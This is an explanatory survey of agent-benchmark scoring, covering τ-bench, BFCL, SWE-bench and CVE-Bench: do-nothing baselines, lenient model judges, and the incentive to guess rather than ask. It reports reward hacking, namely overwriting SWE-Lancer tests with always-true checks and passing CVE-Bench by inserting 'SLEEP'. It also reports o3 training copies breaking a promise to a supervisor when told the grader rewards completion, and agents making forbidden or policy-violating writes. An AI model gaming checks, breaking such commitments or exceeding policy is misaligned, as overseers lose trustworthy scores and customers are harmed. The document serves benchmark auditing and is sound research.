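# How benchmark reward design shapes the measured behaviour of tool-using AI agents

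## What an agent benchmark measures and how it assigns a score

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for an AI agent and the software that runs the agent on each task and gives the result a numerical score. The agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool might be a flight search, a web browser or a command line. Software called a scaffold, or harness, supplies the prompts, the tools and the loop in which the model acts.

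Scoring an agent is harder than scoring older multiple-choice tests of AI, where a program could compare each answer with a key. An agent produces a changed database, a code patch or a long conversation, and someone has to write a rule for judging whether the result counts as success. Developers also use such rules to train agents, so a flaw can distort both the reported score and the next model's behaviour.

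### A customer-service episode

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one airline example, the customer has a ticket to Los Angeles but wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. If the ticket can't be changed, the customer would accept cancelling it and booking a new one. The agent has a policy document that forbids changing basic economy tickets, or cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking.

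The agent calls a tool that looks up the reservation. The result shows a basic economy ticket, booked 21 hours earlier. The agent explains that it cannot change the ticket but can still cancel it and book another. The customer tells it to cancel, and the agent calls a second tool, which sets the reservation's status in the database to "cancelled". When the customer model sends a stop signal, the conversation ends and scoring begins.

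An episode is one such attempt at a task, from the first message to the end of the interaction. A turn is one exchange within the episode, made up of a user message or tool result and the agent's response to it. Here the lookup, the explanation and the cancellation belong to three successive turns. Usage varies, and *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor benchmark, counts each action by either side as a turn. The trajectory is the record of everything the agent said and did during the episode.

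The reference solution, often called "gold", is what the benchmark's author recorded as correct, and the agent never sees it. It can be a final state or a list of actions. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses both a gold final state and the gold sequence of tools that leads to it. In τ-bench, the reference solution consists of the database changes a correct agent would make, plus any facts the customer needs to hear.

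A scoring rule is a function that assigns a number, called the reward, to an episode. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. In τ-bench the rule is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference database, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money each of two options would save her. The agent scores 1 if that return is its only change to the database and the strings "54.04" and "41.64" appear in its messages. The wording around those figures and the number of lookups don't affect the score. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that processes the return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but can still score 1.

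The main score is usually the average reward over all tasks. Because the simulated conversations vary from run to run, Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. Coding researchers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent passes four of eight attempts at a task, its average is 50%, its pass^2 is 21% and its pass@2 is 79%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the best when τ-bench appeared in 2024, averaged about 61% on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

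### The main families of rule

Most scoring rules belong to one of these families, or combine several:

- Final-state comparison checks the database, website or files that the agent leaves behind, as τ-bench does.
- Tests run the agent's code and check how it behaves. SWE-bench, one of the coding benchmarks that *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) surveys, grades fixes for real software issues with unit tests.
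- Text matching compares the agent's answer with a recorded string. GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, looks only at a near-exact match of the final answer, according to *Designing for Doubt* (2026).
- A model judge is another language model that reads the work and grades it. In the coding benchmark *sudo L7* (2026), the judge marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail and cites its evidence.
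- Partial credit gives a fraction of the full reward for doing part of the task.
- Turn-level reward gives a number to a single step. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) works at a similar grain when it credits each tool call that obtains needed evidence, along with the calls that prepare the way.

τ²-bench lets task writers choose among five checks: the final database, assertions about the final state (such as "the phone has service"), plain-language assertions about the conversation, the information the agent passed on, and whether the recorded actions occurred. The telecom tasks use only the final-state assertions, so an agent that restores the customer's service passes even if it does so through actions other than the recorded ones.

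### Capability, propensity and measured performance

A benchmark score depends on an agent's habits as well as its ability, though people usually read it as a measure of ability. Capability is what an agent can do when suitably set up and prompted, and propensity is what it tends to do when several courses of action are open. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in much the same words. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Measured performance is what the benchmark records. An airline agent that can read the policy well but habitually passes difficult customers to a human colleague will fail repeatedly. If refusal is the correct response to a task, an agent that habitually refuses will do well on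 it even with a poor grasp of the policy.

Capabilities and propensities also need different mathematical models. The standard model in test theory gives the probability of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how steeply the probability rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this cannot be right for propensities, since both too much and too little of a tendency can cause failure. They multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ)), and rescale the product, so that success is likely only when the propensity θ lies between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain,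 a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, though both may be able to calculate the averages.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that, among systems of similar capability, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance, and that capability and propensity together predicted results better than either did alone. They used prompts to raise and lower the models' propensities, which they estimated on deliberately easy questions. The work is therefore good evidence that a tendency can change a score while ability stays the same, but weaker evidence about how much agents differ without such prompts.

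Scores also depend on the test conditions. Average success in τ²-bench was around 20% lower when agents had to guide a simulated user through the steps than when they controlled every tool themselves. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), changing the scaffold made some models more resistant to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and others less resistant. *Beyond Task Success* gives every model the same tools and environment to make the remaining differences attributable to capability. A shared scaffold removes one source of variation, but equally able agents can still differ in how readily they make another search.

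### Four ways a scoring rule matters

A scoring rule may affect only the reported number, but it can also change how the agent behaves. Developers can train the agent on the rule or tune prompts and scaffolds to it, and the agent can adjust its behaviour if it sees or infers the rule.

Rescoring existing runs isolates the effect of the scoring rule, because the agents' behaviour stays the same. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. Under its main rule, an agent fails if it avoids every critical action but gives the user no sign that it has held back. Under an alternative rule that gives full credit for such silence, the model Kimi K2.5 gains 24.1 percentage points, and the correlation between the new and original rankings of 17 models is 0.809, where 1 would mean an identical order. *sudo L7* makes this kind of comparison easy because its judge is not given the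 severity of each criterion, so researchers can apply new weights to the stored verdicts without grading the runs again.

When a rule trains the agent, it changes the behaviour itself. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a rule scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. Attempt i, with reward r_i, receives the value A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the group's rewards. If four attempts at the flight task earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the success receives (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each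 failure receives (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then pushes the model towards every word of the successful attempt and away from every word of the failures, applying the same A_i throughout each attempt. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group has no effect.

Had two of the four attempts succeeded, each success would have received only +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger values for tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. More important for agents, GRPO can act only on differences that affect the score. The rule in τ-bench gives the same score of 1 whether or not the agent asks the customer to confirm a return, so training on it would not directly reward asking. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for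 Code Agent RL* (2026) tries to add such distinctions for coding. A model judge compares all the attempts at a task and ranks those that passed the tests by quality, and the ranking adjusts the training signal. Grading is slow, taking about 2,000 seconds per group with Claude Opus 5 as the judge and about 600 with a judge trained for the purpose.

Developers can tune the scaffold around a model without changing the model itself. A team that tries several prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one has fitted its scaffold to the scoring rule, whether or not that prompt would help real customers. Tuning can also leak test data into the scaffold. On 8 December 2025, Princeton's HAL leaderboard withdrew one set of τ-bench results because the scaffold's file of worked demonstrations contained examples from the test set, according to the leaderboard's page *TAU-bench Airline*.

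The agent may also respond directly to the scoring rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers told models the penalty for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Leading models abstained more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximised their score. Another test found almost no response to the stated penalty. These tests involved answering questions, without long chains of tool calls.

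In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour when the prompt doesn't mention them. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from partway through its training and trained them further on invented documents, which described a grader that rewards either completing the task or honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. These copies had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe any released product. An agent could also learn about its scoring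 more directly, by reading the grading criteria. *sudo L7* guards against this by copying the criteria into the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Treating a score as evidence of ability requires two assumptions, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the score indicates success if and only if the agent did the task. Zhu and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

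A task is valid if an agent can pass it if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. Validity fails when an agent without the ability can pass, as when an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. It also fails when a capable agent cannot pass. Princeton's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

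Outcome validity fails when a code patch passes the tests but leaves the bug in place. It can also fail through reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In some cases, whether a score is correct depends on what the task includes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* cites a finding by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that in 27% to 78% of reported successes, the agent reached the correct final state while violating the required procedure. Those scores are correct if only the final state matters, but they would be errors in τ-bench, which is designed to test whether agents follow a company's rules.

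An agent's propensities can weaken a task's validity as a test of ability, even when the answer key is right and the tests are sound. For example, an agent that could complete a booking may fail the task because it stops to ask about a missing detail and runs out of steps. *Designing for Doubt* argues that under most current scoring rules, such an agent would on average score at least as well by guessing as by asking.

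## Checking the final result: state comparisons, tests and judges

Most benchmarks for tool-using agents score an episode by how it ended, using a state comparison, tests or a model judge. All three methods sometimes pass failed work or fail good work, and their errors depend largely on the information they use.

### How τ-bench computes its reward

To set r_action, the scoring program in τ-bench works out the correct final database afresh after each episode:

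1. It computes a hash of the database that the agent left behind. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any record changes.
2. It reloads the original database and carries out the reference actions.
3. It hashes the result. If the two hashes match, r_action is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
If the task has no required strings, r_output is 1 automatically. The agent can take any route to the right database, but it gets no credit for coming close. Suppose the reference actions for the flight task are a cancellation and a new booking. An agent that cancels correctly and then books the wrong flight scores 0, just like an agent that never finds the reservation.

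The comparison also assumes that each task has only one correct final database. Barres and colleagues explain that carefully written customer instructions help to ensure this. But the model playing the customer doesn't always follow them. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the simulated retail customer, with critical errors at 12%. If the simulated customer accepts the wrong exchange, the databases differ and the agent scores 0, even though the customer made the mistake.

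### Why an agent that does nothing passes 38% of airline tasks

In some τ-bench tasks, the agent should refuse the request. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that cannot be changed under the policy, and a good agent looks up the booking, reads the rule and declines. The reference solution for such a task contains no action that alters the database.

An agent that returns only empty messages gets full marks on a task if the reference actions leave the database unchanged and the customer needs no particular string. The agent leaves the database unchanged too, so the hashes match and r_action is 1. No string is required, so r_output is also 1. Zhu and colleagues found that such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, three percentage points less than the agent that returned only empty messages.

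A working agent can score lower than a silent one because it sometimes makes changes it should not make, which a silent agent never does. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) recorded every database write (a tool call that changes data) in runs of τ²-bench. In 19.3% of airline episodes, agents without added safeguards made a write when the reference solution included none. If refusal tasks are as common in τ²-bench as in the original airline set, the agents made a forbidden change in about half of those tasks.

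On a refusal task, the rule gives the same score to an agent that explains the fare conditions correctly, one that invents a false reason, one that refuses every request and one that has crashed. An airline score of 45% could therefore come from moderate skill or from a strong tendency to refuse plus success on a few easy bookings. Publishing the score of an agent that does nothing alongside the other scores would help readers interpret them, and Zhu and colleagues ask for such baselines in their checklist.

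Zhu and colleagues say the flaw overestimates performance by 38%, but that figure is the score of an agent with no ability. It doesn't measure how much the flaw inflated any real agent's result. Some of the GPT-4o agent's refusals may have been based on a correct reading of the policy.

The text check has a similar weakness. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required string appears verbatim in the database, so an agent that pastes the whole database into a message will include it. Pasting changes no records, so the same agent also passes the refusal tasks and scores 40% on the airline set overall.

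### What τ²-bench checks in each domain

τ²-bench has a partial remedy in its telecom domain. Its authors built the telecom tasks from small problems, each with a function that creates the fault, a function that repairs it and an assertion that tests for success. One problem starts by switching on the phone's airplane mode. The repair switches it off, and the assertion checks that the phone has service. The task generator runs the repairs to confirm that the assertions then hold. It also confirms that the task stays unsolved until every repair has run, so an agent that does nothing should fail.

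The other domains use different checks, some of which have changed between releases:

- **Retail.** Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, compare two releases. Version 1.0.0 keeps the database comparison but drops the search for required information. It adds plain-language assertions, which a model judges, to 112 of the 114 tasks.
- **Airline.** Version 1.0.0 also changes the reference actions or customer scenarios of some airline and retail tasks without changing their identifiers. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the benchmark for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, requires correct tool calls and has a grading model decide whether the agent met goals written in plain language.
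- **Telecom.** Inspect Evals describes a stricter rule than the original assertions about the final state, since the agent must also make any required tool calls correctly.
- **Banking.** This domain arrived with τ³-Bench, a later extension in which the agent must search 698 company documents. Sierra, the company that publishes the benchmark, scores it by the updates to the database. According to Inspect Evals, most tasks compare the final database with the result of replaying the required actions, and the rest check that the agent performed those actions.

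The τ³-Bench release also corrected wrong expected actions in the three older domains. Outside auditors at Amazon had found many of these errors. A newer release can give a different result for the same recorded run, so scores should be reported with the release number.

Comparing the whole database catches unwanted changes anywhere in it, but fails an agent that reaches an acceptable result that differs from the reference. Assertions accept every result that satisfies them, but they cover only what their author thought to check. An agent that restored a customer's mobile data and also altered an unrelated phone line would pass unless an assertion covered that line. Zhu and colleagues recommend including every state a successful agent could reach in the reference and also checking parts of the system the agent should leave alone, both of which get harder as the task gets wider.

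### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The do-nothing agent comes from Zhu and colleagues' audit of ten benchmarks. They based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on earlier reports of faults, a survey of good practice and their experience of building benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. They gave each benchmark one point for each item it satisfied, and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found.

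SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. Without the password, an agent couldn't read the files, but it could still list and overwrite them. An agent could replace each test with a statement that is always true, such as "1 equals 1", and score 100% without building anything.

In KernelBench, agents write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and the benchmark compares each kernel's output with that of a correct program on random inputs. The tests varied the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or layout in memory, so a kernel could pass even if it would fail on any other layout. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier project, they found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

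In WebArena, where agents use websites, the text check ignored anything extra in an answer, so an agent could pass by including the right string among wrong ones. The model judge also accepted empty replies to tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". These faults raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, had faults that lowered scores. Its checkers looked for particular elements on live web pages that had since changed. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section and understated one leading agent's performance there by 28 points.

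These figures are not directly comparable. The results for KernelBench and OSWorld come from rescoring work that agents had done. The SWE-Lancer result is the most an agent could gain by tampering and does not measure how often agents tampered. All ten benchmarks also had shortcomings in reporting, and eight were reported with no mention of weaknesses in their design.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent sends a query that tells the database to pause if a condition is true, then infers from the response time whether it is. The checker looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database log. But the log includes the word even if the command never ran, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. This fault overstated performance by 32.5%.

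In another attack, the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but the checker recorded only whether anything had contacted that server. Agents passed this test so consistently in trial runs that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug. They found that the agent was on the same network and could contact the server itself. Blocking that route lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, the repairs reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result.

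### Wrong code that passes and good work that fails

In SWE-bench, an agent's patch counts as a success if the tests that failed because of the software issue now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. If the issue affects both empty and long lists but the tests cover only long ones, a patch that fixes only the long ones counts as a success.

UTBoost, a study by Yu and colleagues, found that an incorrect patch could pass in 7.7% of tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 5.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set whose tests people had checked by hand. Zhu and colleagues, who cite the study, say that as a result 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong. A small share of tasks can change many positions because neighbouring agents are often only a few tasks apart.

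Test software can also reject correct code. Wang and colleagues wanted to train on tasks from SWE-smith, a large collection similar to SWE-bench, and first ran each task's own reference fix through the tests. The software restores certain files to their original version before testing. For one type of test, these include the source file that the fix may have edited, so the software undoes the fix and then reports a failure. Wang and colleagues found that 896 of 35,530 tasks might be affected. They also submitted a patch that left the bug in place and required at least one test to fail. This second check is the coding equivalent of the do-nothing agent. Running both checks takes little work and exposes many faulty tasks.

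*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 150 episodes in which agents operated a computer through its screen and were scored as failing by one of five benchmarks. Two language models examined each episode, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the episodes, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. The benchmarks were wrong about 15.3% of the failures (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the episodes the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken.

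| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Task done but rejected | Task broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The causes differed between benchmarks. OSWorld's checkers missed valid alternative solutions, and one of its tasks asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information. In WebArena, an agent correctly listed five recommended books but failed the answer check. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, where one search engine returned an error and another showed a CAPTCHA. WorkArena, which checks specific records in business software, had no confirmed errors, though 24 episodes is too few to rule them out.

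Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, and the SWE-bench studies looked for false passes, so neither approach can show whether the benchmarks understate or overstate success overall. Estimating the net error requires a sample of both passes and failures.

### Model judges compared with state checks

Im's study includes both. It covers 2,160 episodes from the airline and retail domains of τ²-bench, with agents built on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Im scored every episode in four ways:

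- τ²-bench's own scoring, which compares the outcome with the reference solution
- a GPT-4.1 mini judge that read the conversation and tool calls
- the same judge with the company's policy document added
- a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a write with whether one occurred

Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the episodes by hand without seeing these verdicts. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy and been right to change the database or leave it alone.

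When the judge read an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. They disagreed so often because the judge passed far more episodes. Im reports that it passed 2,065, about 96%, while the benchmark passed 1,153, about 53%. The high pass rate also explains much of the judge's consistency, since two unrelated judges that each passed nearly everything would agree about nine times in ten.

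The human labels suggest that the judge was far too lenient. It wrongly passed about 40% of all episodes and wrongly failed about 2%. The benchmark's scoring wrongly passed 7% and wrongly failed 11%. Because these errors partly cancel out, the benchmark's average success rate came within a few points of the human figure, even though about 18% of its individual verdicts were wrong. All of those wrong verdicts still affect anyone who trains an agent on them or uses them to diagnose failures.

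In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a forbidden write. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that did not qualify for cancellation, and the agent cancelled it. The conversation was polite and smooth. Im had shortened long transcripts for this judge, so he repeated the test with full transcripts and added two stronger models.

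| Method | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench's own scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Write rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
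| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

Without the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, did better but still passed more than half of the forbidden writes. With the document, it caught them all but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the people considered entirely correct, so it was no more accurate.

The write rule caught all 11 episodes largely because of how Im defined them. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write if people judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a write that the task did not call for, which is the kind of write the rule is designed to flag. A fairer test is the full set of 53 episodes in which people judged the decision about changing the database to be wrong. The write rule caught 24 of these, compared with 40 for the benchmark's scoring and 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy. The write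 rule missed 25 episodes in which the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one, or made it at the wrong time. It would also pass the do-nothing agent on every refusal task.

The study's two annotators also worked for the same organisation, and its sample of 120 episodes is too small to show whether the write rule is better or worse than the strongest judge. Im cites a study by Advani of 9,876 trajectories from the same benchmark that also supports the finding that model judges are lenient. Judges in that study scored at most 0.65 at telling failed episodes from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

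Rewriting a judge's instructions can make it slightly less lenient. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used τ-bench episodes with known results to rewrite a judge's grading instructions automatically. The false-pass rate fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, but the drop came entirely from three episodes, and overall agreement with the true results did not improve significantly. Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter most because they put a broken agent into service, whereas a false failure only leads to a retry. That priority is reasonable when deciding whether to release an agent, but it is less suitable for measuring ability, because a checker that rejects unusual but valid solutions will underrate the agents that find them.

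### Policy breaches behind a correct final state

An agent can break the rules and still leave the database in the correct state. For example, the airline agent might cancel a basic economy ticket without checking when the customer bought it. If the customer happened to buy it 21 hours ago, the cancellation is allowed and the hashes match. The same behaviour would have scored 0 if the ticket had been bought two days earlier, because the cancellation would have broken the policy.

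Im cites an audit of τ²-bench's airline domain by Rabinovich and colleagues, which found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data were hidden policy violations, even when the final state matched the reference. Cao, Driouich and Thomas found a much higher range, but they counted successful episodes rather than tool calls. An episode can contain several calls, and a single violating call makes the whole episode count as a violation.

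Reading the whole trajectory does not reliably solve the problem. In work by Mohammadi that Im also cites, judges found only 45% of the defects in trajectories that ended with a correct answer. In Im's study, the four methods agreed with people on policy compliance 59.5% to 67.2% of the time, below the 68.8% that calling every episode compliant would have scored.

People also found policy compliance hard to judge. The two annotators initially agreed in 65% of episodes. They then adopted a narrower definition, which counted an episode as compliant if its final state followed the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes along the way. Agreement rose to 74%, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because both annotators were now labelling more episodes compliant. The narrower definition would also count the carelessly cancelled ticket as compliant, because the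 final state in that case follows the policy.

### What the alternatives cost

State checks remain attractive despite these faults. A database comparison needs no model call, gives the same result every time and does not penalise an agent for taking an unexpected route. Most of the effort goes into writing a complete and correct reference for every task beforehand. That is practical for a fixed set of 50 airline tasks but much less so for a live service, which has no references for future requests. Quinn and colleagues add that some checks would be harmful in a live system, where testing whether a refund works means issuing one.

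Requiring particular actions would catch some breaches that a state check misses, such as failing to look up the booking. But the task author then has to anticipate every acceptable solution, and an agent that solves the problem in another way fails the check. The write rule takes far less work to prepare, because the author only has to decide whether the agent should change anything for each type of request. However, it doesn't check whether the change was right.

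Model judges are cheap to run and need no reference solution. Judging all 2,160 episodes with GPT-4.1 mini and the policy document cost Im $5.10, or about a quarter of a cent each. Checking whether the judge is accurate takes much more work. Im needed two people to label 120 episodes separately and then resolve disagreements in 62 of them. This check has to be repeated for each new judge or prompt, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the policy show.

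A company could also check an action before it takes effect. Im tested having a second model review each proposed write, but this did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. In one retail episode, the reviewing model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The status was in the shop's records, but the model received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status began at character 950.

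Im suggests writing a separate test on the recorded events for each clear clause of a policy and leaving the ambiguous clauses to people. A test for the 24-hour rule, for instance, could require the agent to look up the booking time before it cancels. Such tests would catch the careless cancellation, but someone would have to write and check each one.

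## Scoring the choice between asking, refusing and acting

A customer tells a trading agent to buy 100 shares at $150 but doesn't name the company. The agent can guess, ask or decline, and the scoring rule determines which choice earns most on average. Suppose a correct action earns 1, a wrong action costs c and asking earns a. If the guess is right with probability p, it is worth p − c(1 − p) on average. Guessing therefore beats asking when

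p − c(1 − p) > a, which is the same as p > (a + c) / (1 + c).

Under binary success scoring, a wrong action scores 0, the same as no action, so the penalty c is 0. If asking also scores 0 (a = 0), guessing has the higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. For an agent that estimates a 30% chance that the customer means Apple, the expected score is 0.3 for guessing and 0 for asking. If a wrong purchase loses 1 point, the expected score for guessing falls to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the agent should ask.

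| Scoring rule | c | a | Guess if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary success, and a question earns nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| A wrong action costs 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| A wrong action costs 9 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| A wrong action costs 1, and a question earns half a point | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Binary success, but the user replies and the agent then succeeds 80% of the time | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under binary grading, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine, including SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". It proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the test-taker's confidence exceeds t.

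That proof concerns single answers. An agent's question doesn't usually end the episode, so the value of a depends on whether someone replies and whether the agent then finishes the job. The simulated customer in τ-bench can reply, so asking can lead to a high score there even though scoring is binary. Asking scores badly if the user can't answer or the agent runs out of steps. *Designing for Doubt* uses the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed without the necessary information or permission. It also cites Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that tests of web agents give zero both for exposing a customer's card details and for declining to act, so c = 0 in the notation above even though the mistake is very harmful.

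Penalizing wrong answers can change rankings substantially. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, rescored published results for eight models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy, with 38.2% of answers correct and 60.8% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it fell to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. A system that never answered would have scored 0 and beaten all eight, because every model gave more wrong answers than right ones. Ravikumar recommends publishing the ranking at several penalties, and leaves open how to apply the method when an agent commits itself gradually over several turns.

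### How BFCL scores a turn with missing information

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests how well models call software functions, and developers often cite it when they release a model. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) audited its 800-item multi-turn part. Each item has a fixed script of user messages and a reference list of the calls the agent should make on each turn.

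The benchmark has four categories of 200 items each, built from the same scenarios. The "base" and "long_context" items give the agent everything it needs. The "miss_param" items leave a necessary value, such as a stock's name, out of one user message. The "miss_func" items remove a necessary function from the agent's tools for one turn. Under BFCL's task definition, the agent should respond to such a turn by asking for what is missing, or replying in words, without calling a tool. The script supplies the missing value or function on the next turn.

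The scorer goes through the turns in order:

1. If the reference has no call for a turn, the scorer skips that turn.
2. If the reference has a call and the agent made none, the item fails.
3. Otherwise, the scorer compares the agent's simulated world with the reference world. It also checks that the agent has obtained the information that the reference calls returned.

The item passes only if no turn fails. The reference list is empty for the turn with missing information, so the scorer skips that turn. The sandbox still carries out any call the agent makes there, so a wrong purchase can make a later turn fail.

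BFCL's maintainers added a check of this turn on 31 October 2024 and removed it on 8 November, explaining that they would instead assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information. The check tested for an absence of output, which is a poor test of whether an agent asked a sensible question, but Liu and Han found that nothing had replaced it by September 2026.

The scripted user can't answer questions because it delivers its lines in a fixed order, whatever the agent writes. In the stock example, the next line names Apple, so an agent that asked which stock to buy appears to get an answer, but it would have received the same line if it had said nothing. If the agent then asks the customer to confirm the purchase, the script moves on to its next line. The item fails because the agent made no call on a turn where the reference includes an order.

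In recorded runs of this item, the result depended only loosely on the agent's decision. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 asked for the name, bought the shares on the next turn and passed. Qwen3.6-27B guessed Apple and bought the right shares, but failed because it made no call on the next turn, when it had nothing left to do. When Liu and Han told gpt-5.4 to act without asking, it ordered a stock called "PROM" and passed, even though the sandbox rejected the symbol and nothing changed.

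However, guessing can reduce an agent's chance of passing the whole item. The published percentages imply that, on the 223 items that Liu and Han analysed most closely, gpt-5.4 passed 61 of the 174 on which it held back (35%) and 12 of the 49 on which it tried to act (24%). The two groups of items may differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how much guessing lowers the pass rate, but it suggests that the agent does best on BFCL by holding back once and then continuing without further questions.

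### Scoring the decision with matched pairs

The skipped turn can still be scored because each BFCL item with missing information is a copy of a base item with one thing removed from one turn. The same request therefore appears once complete and once incomplete, and the agent should act only on the complete version.

Liu and Han started from the 400 items with missing information. They dropped items with wrong reference solutions, items with more than one empty turn, and pairs that differed in more than the missing information, which left 365 pairs. In 134 of these, the reference solution only looks something up or logs in, so there is no consequential action to withhold. They read the other 231 pairs without looking at any agent's output and removed eight in which the agent didn't need to ask, including one whose "incomplete" message was identical to the complete one.

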